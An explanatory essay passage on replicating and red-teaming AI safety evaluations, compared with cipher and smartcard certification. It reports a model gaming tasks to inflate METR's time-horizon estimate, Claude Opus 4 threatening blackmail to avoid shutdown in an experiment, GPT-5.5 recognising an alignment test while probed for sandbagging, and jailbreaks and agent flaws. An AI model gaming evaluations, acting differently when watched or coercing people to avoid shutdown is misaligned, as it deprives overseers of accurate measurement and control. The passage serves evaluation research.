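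A matching hash doesn't show that the questions are good or that no developer saw them early. It also doesn't rule out selective reporting, because an evaluator could commit to ten tests, run them all, and later publish only the file for the one the system passed. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to register each commitment publicly before testing, including the system's name and the planned test date, and eventually account for every commitment. If the material is too dangerous to release, the custodian would have to check the hashes on the public's behalf.

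## How do independent teams repeat and attack an evaluation?

A matching hash shows that an evaluator didn't rewrite the test afterwards, but not that the result was right. To check the result, another team has to test the system. It can rerun the same protocol, write a new test of the same property, or search for a counterexample, which is a single case of the system doing what its developer says it won't do.

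| Job | Errors it can reveal | Errors it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the protocol | Luck, mistakes in running or scoring the test, unreported choices | Bad questions, a biased scorer, attacks the protocol leaves out |
| Write a fresh test | Leaked, memorised or unrepresentative questions | A poor definition of the property, if both tests share it |
| Search for a counterexample | A false claim that the system never fails | How often the system fails in ordinary use |

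### Rerunning the same test

The international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government bodies, has organised joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models and compare methods. If two institutes get different results, they have to work out which part of the set-up differed. A single difference can change a score greatly.

This happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it using two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the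 model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

If a protocol said only to run Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one team could report 17.5% and another 99.9% without either making a mistake. Readers can also mistakenly compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

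OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using the same harness when comparing models, and the strongest credible harness when finding out what a model can do. A certificate that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires testing with the strongest credible harness, because a real user could choose that harness. A real user could also use more tokens. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token limit in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A rerun at the lower limit might have reproduced the original score perfectly and still underestimated the model.

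### New questions for the same property

If a system does worse on new questions, the old ones may have leaked, or the new ones may be harder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for a famous test of image classifiers, following the test's original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The classifiers that did best on the old photographs generally still did best on the new ones, which is evidence against overfitting to a test that researchers had used for years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

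Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems, and tried to match the difficulty of a popular older set. Some families of language models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Scores tended to drop more for models that more readily reproduced the text of the old problems, which is hard to explain by a difference in difficulty alone.

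When METR expanded the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

A fresh test of a safety claim would include new forbidden requests, which would probably expose a developer that had blocked only the old ones. But these would still cover only situations the testers had thought of. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested.

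### Looking for a counterexample

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company's engineers first thought nobody could exploit them, but CAISI then built an attack that worked about half the time. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI would probably have missed them by rerunning its own tests, since its engineers hadn't realised how dangerous they were.

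The UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking after six hours of expert work. It worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A certificate saying that the tested version resisted universal jailbreaks would therefore have been false, whatever OpenAI's earlier tests had found.

Competitors can also act as independent testers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. A rival has less reason than the developer to want a clean result. But each company used tests it had developed in-house, so it may have overlooked the same problems in its rival's models as in its own.

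### From choosing the teams to publishing the result

The developer usually chooses who attacks its model, so it can avoid the teams it fears most. It may not even name the teams it chose. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said it had used outside organisations but preferred not to disclose their identities. Readers can't judge the skill of an unnamed team, so its failure to break the evaluation is poor evidence. It would be better if the body that issues the certificate appointed the teams.

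The teams then need access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. For its work on biological safeguards, the UK institute received versions of OpenAI's models with some protections removed, and it produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Removing one safeguard lets testers check whether the next would stop an attacker who got past the first. Access to the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, would also let testers retrain the model, which was the auditors' best method in the sandbagging game.

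Reading the logs can change how a team interprets a clean result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead to restrictions on it, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples. A team that could see only the answers would have had too much confidence in the result.

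Before testing begins, the organiser and the teams should agree on the claim, the permitted methods, the time allowed and what counts as a break. Payment shouldn't depend on the result, because a prize for breaks gives people a reason to exaggerate them. Even with a flat fee, a team that hopes for more work from the same client has a reason to go easy. The issuer could reduce that incentive by drawing teams at random from a list of qualified ones.

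Someone also has to settle disputes about breaks. OpenAI's engineers would presumably have dismissed both of CAISI's flaws if they had made the final decision when they first saw them. An arbiter who works for neither side could ask the attacking team to repeat the attack in front of witnesses. For a disputed jailbreak, experts could grade the answers without knowing whether each came from the guarded model or an unguarded one.

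After testers break a system, the developer repairs it, and somebody has to test it again. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and that its own external red teams had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks. However, the UK institute was unable to verify the final version. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but checking that a system blocks jailbreaks that testers have already verified tests it only against known attacks.

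A retest must run long enough that finding no jailbreak is meaningful evidence of a repair. Suppose the repair achieved nothing, and experts still take six hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. The probability that they find nothing in t hours is e^(−t/6), which is 37% after six hours and 5% after 18. A six-hour retest that found nothing would therefore be weak evidence of a repair. Even 18 hours is only a rough guide, because a single success is little evidence of the average time.

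The team should publish what it did whether or not it succeeded. OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting the claim, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's behaviour, and the checks for cheating or sandbagging. As with hashed tests, the organiser should register every campaign in advance.

### Bounties, contests, hired teams and embedded evaluators

| Arrangement | Usual access | What it does well | Where it falls short |
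|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The product, as a customer would see it | Attracts outsiders at little cost if they fail | Nobody knows how hard most entrants tried |
| Open contest | Tasks and versions set by the organiser | Brings many people and ideas to the same target | The best attackers may stay away |
| Commissioned team | Negotiated, sometimes with safeguards removed | Provides known skill and effort | Few people, who may depend on the client |
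| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, records and staff | Can check how the company reached its conclusions | The company can still limit what it sees and publishes |

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's laboratory for weeks or months and can find out things that no attack on the finished product would reveal, such as how many campaigns the developer ran against versions it abandoned. But a handful of embedded staff will have fewer ideas than a crowd. A certificate about resistance to jailbreaks would be better supported if a commissioned team and an open contest had both attacked the system, and an embedded evaluator had checked that customers received that same version.

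### Are the teams really independent?

Two separate teams can still share the blind spots described earlier, for instance if both use the same attack programs or receive the same briefing from the developer. Having different funders makes the teams less likely to share a reason to stop early or describe a break as minor, but it doesn't remove those blind spots.

If the teams find flaws, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's flaws, so its own 10 are perhaps two thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the teams have found 14, which would leave one undiscovered. If only 3 flaws were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 40, with 21 undiscovered.

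The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Teams with similar habits tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Organisers also can't use the method when neither team finds anything. They could instead plant 100 flaws in test systems. If two teams each miss 30 of them independently, both should miss about nine, so the second team would find 21 that the first missed. If both miss 25, the second team adds only five.

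An organiser can start a thousand copies of an AI attacking agent, each with no memory of the others, but they all have the same training. In AuditBench, fresh copies of one agent tended to miss the same kinds of flaw from run to run. Nasr and colleagues' automated search also failed to break some scenarios that human entrants had broken.

Agents built on models from different companies might share fewer blind spots, but they would still have learned from much of the same public text, and some might refuse to attack. Until an organiser has measured the overlap, it would be safest to count all the runs of one agent as a single campaign. AI attackers are better suited to reruns, where the organiser wants the same instructions followed repeatedly. They can also help human attackers, as when the UK institute's experts used OpenAI's coding agent to build tools for their attack on GPT-5.5.

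### When the second result disagrees

Retesting often weakens claims of safety, as it did for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, but it can also weaken claims of danger. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly and colleagues (2024) found that earlier graders often counted a jailbreak as successful when the model hadn't refused, even if its answer was useless. When they also scored whether answers were specific and convincing, many attacks looked far less effective.

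More recently, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. If a regulator had set a danger threshold at ten hours, the model would have been judged over it unless somebody had read the transcripts.

Tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer or users, have attracted similar criticism. In a July 2025 report, the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many such studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional manager's affair if he shut it down. The researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail, which is a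 legitimate way to find a counterexample to the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone. Headlines wrongly presented the result as evidence of what the model would ordinarily do.

A claim of danger can also grow on a second look, as it did with CAISI's two apparently harmless flaws.

### Why so few teams try

An outsider who attacks a model without permission may break the developer's terms of use. Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії* describes a 2024 open letter in which more than 100 AI researchers asked companies for a legal and technical "safe harbour". They feared that companies would sue them or close their accounts for testing safety without explicit approval. A safe harbour would protect researchers acting in good faith from both.

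Companies can reasonably object that a criminal could pose as a researcher. But they could require researchers to register, keep records and report dangerous findings privately before publishing. They could also keep their usual controls on the most dangerous material. Registration would deter some skilled people, so companies would still need anonymous reports.

Teams that do get permission often have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Developers have an interest in protecting trade secrets, and the details of a working attack can be dangerous. But a general veto would let a company suppress failures and publish successes, so its published null results would be very weak evidence. More than 200 researchers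 have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer remove narrow categories of information and have evaluators disclose the removal and how it affects their conclusions.

Evaluators may also censor themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI. They needed six days over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of making developers less willing to invite outsiders had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

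Teams can't rerun an evaluation if the tested version is no longer available. Developers often update models and safeguards, so a later team that gets a different result can't tell whether the first team was wrong or the system changed. An issuer could require the developer to keep a working copy of the model, its safeguards and the harness for as long as the certificate is valid. Keeping old versions secure would cost money, but the developer could restrict access to approved teams.

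Testing is also expensive. Repeating every Astra run in the ARC-AGI-3 table would cost about $360,000 at the listed prices, excluding staff. Developers also have to keep unreleased models available to outsiders. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalled that this had been a "big pain" while Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment system. One suggestion in the discussion was that at least one person at METR should have access to any model that at least ten people at a laboratory can use. This rule would spare outsiders from negotiating access to each new model, though one person couldn't test very much.

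### What became of the embedded-evaluator promises?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Reuters reports that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

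Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may do the work well, but a good report from it would persuade fewer sceptics.

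Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, which takes no money from AI companies. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

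Anthropic offers other evaluators less. It has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding the group's rights. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to catch the team's mistakes.

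METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Employee-level access should let its embedded team check some of those answers itself.

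OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. The post by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms of its four agreements:

| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
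| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

These are useful tasks, and Transluce's is close to a test of the evaluation itself. But the assessors have less access than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This might deter an employee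 who wants to report a problem discreetly.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may disclose that the company refused to confirm something. These terms are better than a veto, but a reader who learns that Apollo couldn't report something still won't know whether it was trivial or decisive.

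OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

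Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report that OpenAI had discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire preferred to remain independent and sell its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire's refusal suggests it values its independence, but it still hopes to sell to the companies it examines.

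thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four engagements checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An issuer would still have to take OpenAI's word for which version the company had tested and how many campaigns it had run.

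## When do certification schemes accept a failure to break?

Governments approved ciphers and security chips partly because attacks on them had failed, long before anyone tested a chatbot. Nobody has proved that the standard cipher for online banking is secure, or that a thief can't extract the key from a bank card. People trust both partly because skilled attackers have failed to break them under published rules that set what the attackers could see and how much effort they had to make.

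### Choosing a cipher in public

*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST, the US standards agency, chose a new cipher, AES. The search began in January 1997, and the winning algorithm had to be public and free for anyone to use. NIST accepted 15 candidates from teams in twelve countries, cut them to five in August 1999, and took comments until May 2000. Researchers submitted 37 papers for the final conference alone.

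Nobody reported an attack on any of the five finalists, so researchers couldn't tell from that which was strongest. They learned more by attacking weakened versions. Each finalist scrambles data in a series of steps called rounds, and a version with fewer rounds is easier to break. Comparing the full number of rounds with the largest number anyone has broken gives a rough safety margin.

| Finalist | Full rounds | Most rounds attacked | Ratio | NIST's view of the margin |
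|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit keys | 10 | 7 | 1.4 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 256-bit keys | 14 | 9 | 1.6 | Adequate |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | High |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 3.6 | High |
| MARS | 16 core rounds | 11 without its outer layers, 5 with them | 1.5 or 3.2 | High |

Most of these partial breaks were useless to a criminal. The seven-round attack on Rijndael with 128-bit keys, for example, required the encrypted form of nearly every possible message. But the partial breaks showed how quickly attacks were improving. In *Improved Cryptanalysis of Rijndael*, Ferguson, Kelsey and colleagues (2001) cut the work of a six-round attack from 2⁷² steps to 2⁴⁴, a factor of about 270 million. Five of the seven researchers had helped design Twofish, a rival cipher, so they had a strong incentive to make Rijndael look weak.

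NIST chose Rijndael, which did not have the highest ratio and whose margin it considered only adequate, after also weighing speed and suitability for different devices. A cipher that is easy to analyse attracts more attacks and can look weaker than an obscure one, and the figures for MARS depend heavily on what counts as a round. Nechvatal and colleagues admit that judging the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork". NIST therefore planned to re-evaluate the standard every five years.

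In 2009, Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich published attacks on all rounds of AES with 192-bit and 256-bit keys. The attacker must obtain messages encrypted under several keys that are related in a particular way. The cipher's designers, Daemen and Rijmen (2012), conclude that a system giving an attacker this access is possible but contrived. Whether these versions of AES have been broken therefore depends on which attackers the security claim covers. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), updated in May 2023, remains in use.

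### The sudden failure of SIKE

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was built on SIDH, a protocol from 2011, and had been in NIST's post-quantum competition since 2017. NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022), submitted on 30 July, describes an attack that recovers the secret key. An improved version of Castryck and Decru's program breaks the smallest standard version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

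SIKE had seemed to have a very large security margin. The best general attack needed roughly as many steps as the fourth root of *p*, a prime number built into the scheme. In the smallest version, *p* has 434 bits, so that attack needed about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Larger versions offered little more protection against the new attack. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that the new attack broke them in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. The program also solved a smaller challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in under five minutes.

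The margin had measured only how well SIKE resisted known attacks. Castryck and Decru used a different idea, based on older mathematics about elliptic curves, and exploited extra information that SIKE's users exchange. Earlier attacks had given some warning. In a 2023 talk, Castryck and Decru listed attacks on versions with unbalanced parameters and on users who kept the same key, though neither had broken the version in the competition.

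NIST had kept SIKE in its competition for further study, and had not adopted it as a standard, when the flaw came out. A certifier that had issued a ten-year certificate on 5 July would have been proved wrong within the month.

### Putting a price on an attack

Common Criteria is an international system for certifying security products. Independent laboratories attack the products, and government bodies issue the certificates. The laboratories don't have to show that a product is unbreakable. Instead, they estimate how much an attacker would need in order to break it. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points for five factors:

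| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, three months 10, over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

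The developer chooses one of five levels of testing. An attack rated at 9 points or fewer fails the product at every level, while one rated at 25 or more is too demanding to fail it at any level. An attack rated at 21 fails the product at level 5 but not at level 4. The certificate therefore always certifies resistance to a particular strength of attacker. FMV, which runs the Swedish scheme, says that an evaluation aimed at basic attackers would not consider attacks that require moderate ability or more.

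The official document gives the example of an attack on a terminal that asks for a PIN. The PIN has at least four digits, none repeated, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit possibilities. The terminal rejects 14 of these because they are simple sequences, such as 3456, which leaves 5,026. An attacker who avoids locking the terminal can try 60 PINs an hour and needs 2,513 tries on average, which takes about 42 hours.

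The attack takes less than a week (1 point) and requires easy access to the terminal (1 point). It requires no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so the total is 2. The published example gives a total of 1, apparently by mistake, but the terminal fails at every level either way.

AI safeguards would rate poorly on the same table. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. That attack would score 6 with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, or 9 if the experts relied on restricted information. Both scores fail at every level. OpenAI might argue for one more point because it bans suspicious accounts, and a total of 10 would be just enough to pass levels 1 and 2. However, the table wasn't designed for language models, and Common Criteria says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may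 need adjusting for other technologies.

Smartcard evaluators use a stricter version that scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of an attacker who extracts an AES key from a chip by statistical analysis:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
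| Knowledge | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Number of chips needed | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The two columns add up to 26. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, requires at least 31 for resistance to attackers with high potential, so this chip would miss the top rating. Scoring the two columns separately would be useful for AI because an expert may need weeks to find a universal jailbreak that someone else can then paste into a chat in seconds. Such a jailbreak would score almost nothing in the second column.

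ENISA also says that testing a new chip at the highest level should take at least about three person-months, and a laboratory that departs from this has to explain why. Laboratories may use "open samples", chips with some protections switched off, but must adjust the rating for the help this gives them. Developers can challenge a rating, and the certification body makes the final decision. After a date set by that body, evaluators stop awarding points for the work of inventing a known technique, so the rating of an unchanged chip can fall.

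### What about 80 evaluations missed

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, September 2024) revealed a flaw in security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The chips were in YubiKey 5 devices, which people use to log in to websites. When a chip produced a digital signature, the time one calculation took depended on a secret number. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals for a few minutes, worked out the number, and used it to recover the device's private key. An attacker with that key can clone the device.

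Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had an independent chance of at least 5% of catching it, the chance that all 80 would miss it was under 2%. The evaluations were surely not independent, because they covered the same software library and probably used similar methods. Evaluations can therefore share a blind spot even in a mature scheme with accredited laboratories and months of expert work.

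The flaw Roche found does not show that the evaluations were worthless. It is famous because they missed it, and the public rarely hears about flaws that laboratories catch before a chip goes on sale. The attack also requires physical access, expensive equipment and unusual skill. NinjaLab, Roche's company, says that using an affected YubiKey is still safer than using no such device.

When Roche published, Infineon had a patch, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. For a while, then, only the flawed software was certified. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI, Germany's information security office, later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software, while its analysis of other products continued. The BSI left it to manufacturers to tell their customers about updates. A spokesperson added that companies could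 update some products but might have to manage the risk in others.

### What AI shares with ciphers and chips

| | AES | Certified chip | Commercial AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | Public | Laboratory sees much of it in confidence | Usually secret, even from many testers |
| Partial breaks that measure the margin | Attacks on fewer rounds | Points for the cost of an attack | Partial jailbreaks, but no agreed scale |
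| Stable version | Unchanged for decades | Often unchanged for years | May change within weeks |
| Theory of why attacks should be hard | Mathematical arguments against known types of attack | The same for its ciphers, plus physical protections | Nothing comparable |

Partial breaks would be the easiest feature for AI evaluators to copy. They could remove safeguards one at a time, or count how many forbidden questions a jailbreak answers, and report how the effort needed to succeed changes. But a cipher's rounds are usually much alike, so breaking seven gives some idea of how hard it would be to break eight. An evaluator who gets past a classifier that reads users' messages learns little about how hard it is to get past one that reads the model's answers.

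Version changes are a bigger problem. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, notes that manufacturers can rarely update smartcards, whereas connected devices often receive patches and mostly face remote attacks. AI models are like connected devices in both respects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Failed attacks on AES accumulate because researchers can still attack the 2001 version, but failed attacks on Fable 5 apply only partly to its successors.

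Repeated repairs can also produce a misleading null result. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client who designed his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the repaired version in two days, and then a third version. The fourth survived the 40 hours in the contract. Schneier thought this left the client worse off in a way, because the cipher was no longer obviously flawed and now came with a written analysis that might discourage others from examining it. An AI developer who patches each jailbreak until the red team's contract runs out has similar evidence.

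The lack of a theory is the hardest gap to close. Rijndael's designers argued mathematically that enough rounds of the cipher would defeat two powerful types of attack, differential and linear cryptanalysis. Developers of language models can't explain in similar detail why a model would keep refusing a request however it is reworded. SIKE also had a theory, but it rested on a mathematical assumption that turned out to be false.

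### Proofs instead of failed attacks

For a few narrow properties of AI systems, researchers can offer a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to guarantee that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer. Their method adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If *p* is above one half, no change smaller than

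R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label. By the arithmetic of clean runs, *p* is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence. If σ is 0.5, then R is about 1.6. Sampling gives a worst-case guarantee here, which it can't do in a red-team exercise, because the defender controls the noise and the theorem covers every attacker who stays within the radius.

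But the radius is tiny. A typical colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, each between 0 and 1. A change of size 1.6, spread evenly, moves each value by only about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of images in a standard test, and only for changes smaller than 0.5. An attacker can easily exceed that limit by rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

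Proofs about language models are just as narrow. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers an attacker who adds a limited number of tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defence deletes tokens in turn and checks each shortened version. One of these must be the original request, so the added tokens can't hide a request the filter would otherwise catch. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the attacker rewords or spreads over several messages, or requests the filter would have missed anyway.

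Mathematicians can define a change in pixel values exactly, but nobody has a formal definition of "helps with chemical weapons". A certificate could cite a proof about part of a system, such as a proof that an agent can't change its plan after reading an email. It would still have to rely on failed attacks to support the broader claim that the system doesn't help with chemical weapons.

### What AI schemes ask for

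The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of models that might pose large-scale risks have to evaluate them rigorously and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. They have to explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They also have to leave a safety margin for errors, including the possibility that testers failed to draw out everything the model could do.

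Under the code, a test that finds nothing is therefore only one input to the developer's argument. This approach is sensible and resembles NIST's use of margins. But the code sets no minimum detection rate, and developers who sign it don't receive a certificate that their model is safe.

California legislators have considered giving certificates a more direct role. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by users. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment makes it easier to trace a bad auditor, but a court still wouldn't know how likely that auditor was to find a flaw. That likelihood becomes much more important when certification provides a legal defence,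 because the developer gains from choosing an organisation that finds little.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance. It combines an audit of a company's controls with outside testing at least every three months. Frequent testing suits products that change often. An insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to want tests that find them, while an auditor paid a flat fee may not. But buyers also need to know how often testers would succeed against a flawed agent, which the testing schedule doesn't determine.

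### Where a failed attack fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer has a red team measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then puts this figure into a model of how many people would attempt misuse, how long they would persist and how much harm they could do. After release, the developer keeps measuring and responds if the safeguards weaken.

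An invented example shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the time a red team needs to get past the safeguards. In it, 100 people a year would misuse an unguarded model, and each gives up after a random time that averages 20 hours. If getting past the safeguards takes *t* hours, the share who persist is e^(−t/20). If the red team needs 60 hours and real attackers need the same time, about five of the 100 would succeed. If real attackers are three times as fast, about 37 would. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, close to 100 would.

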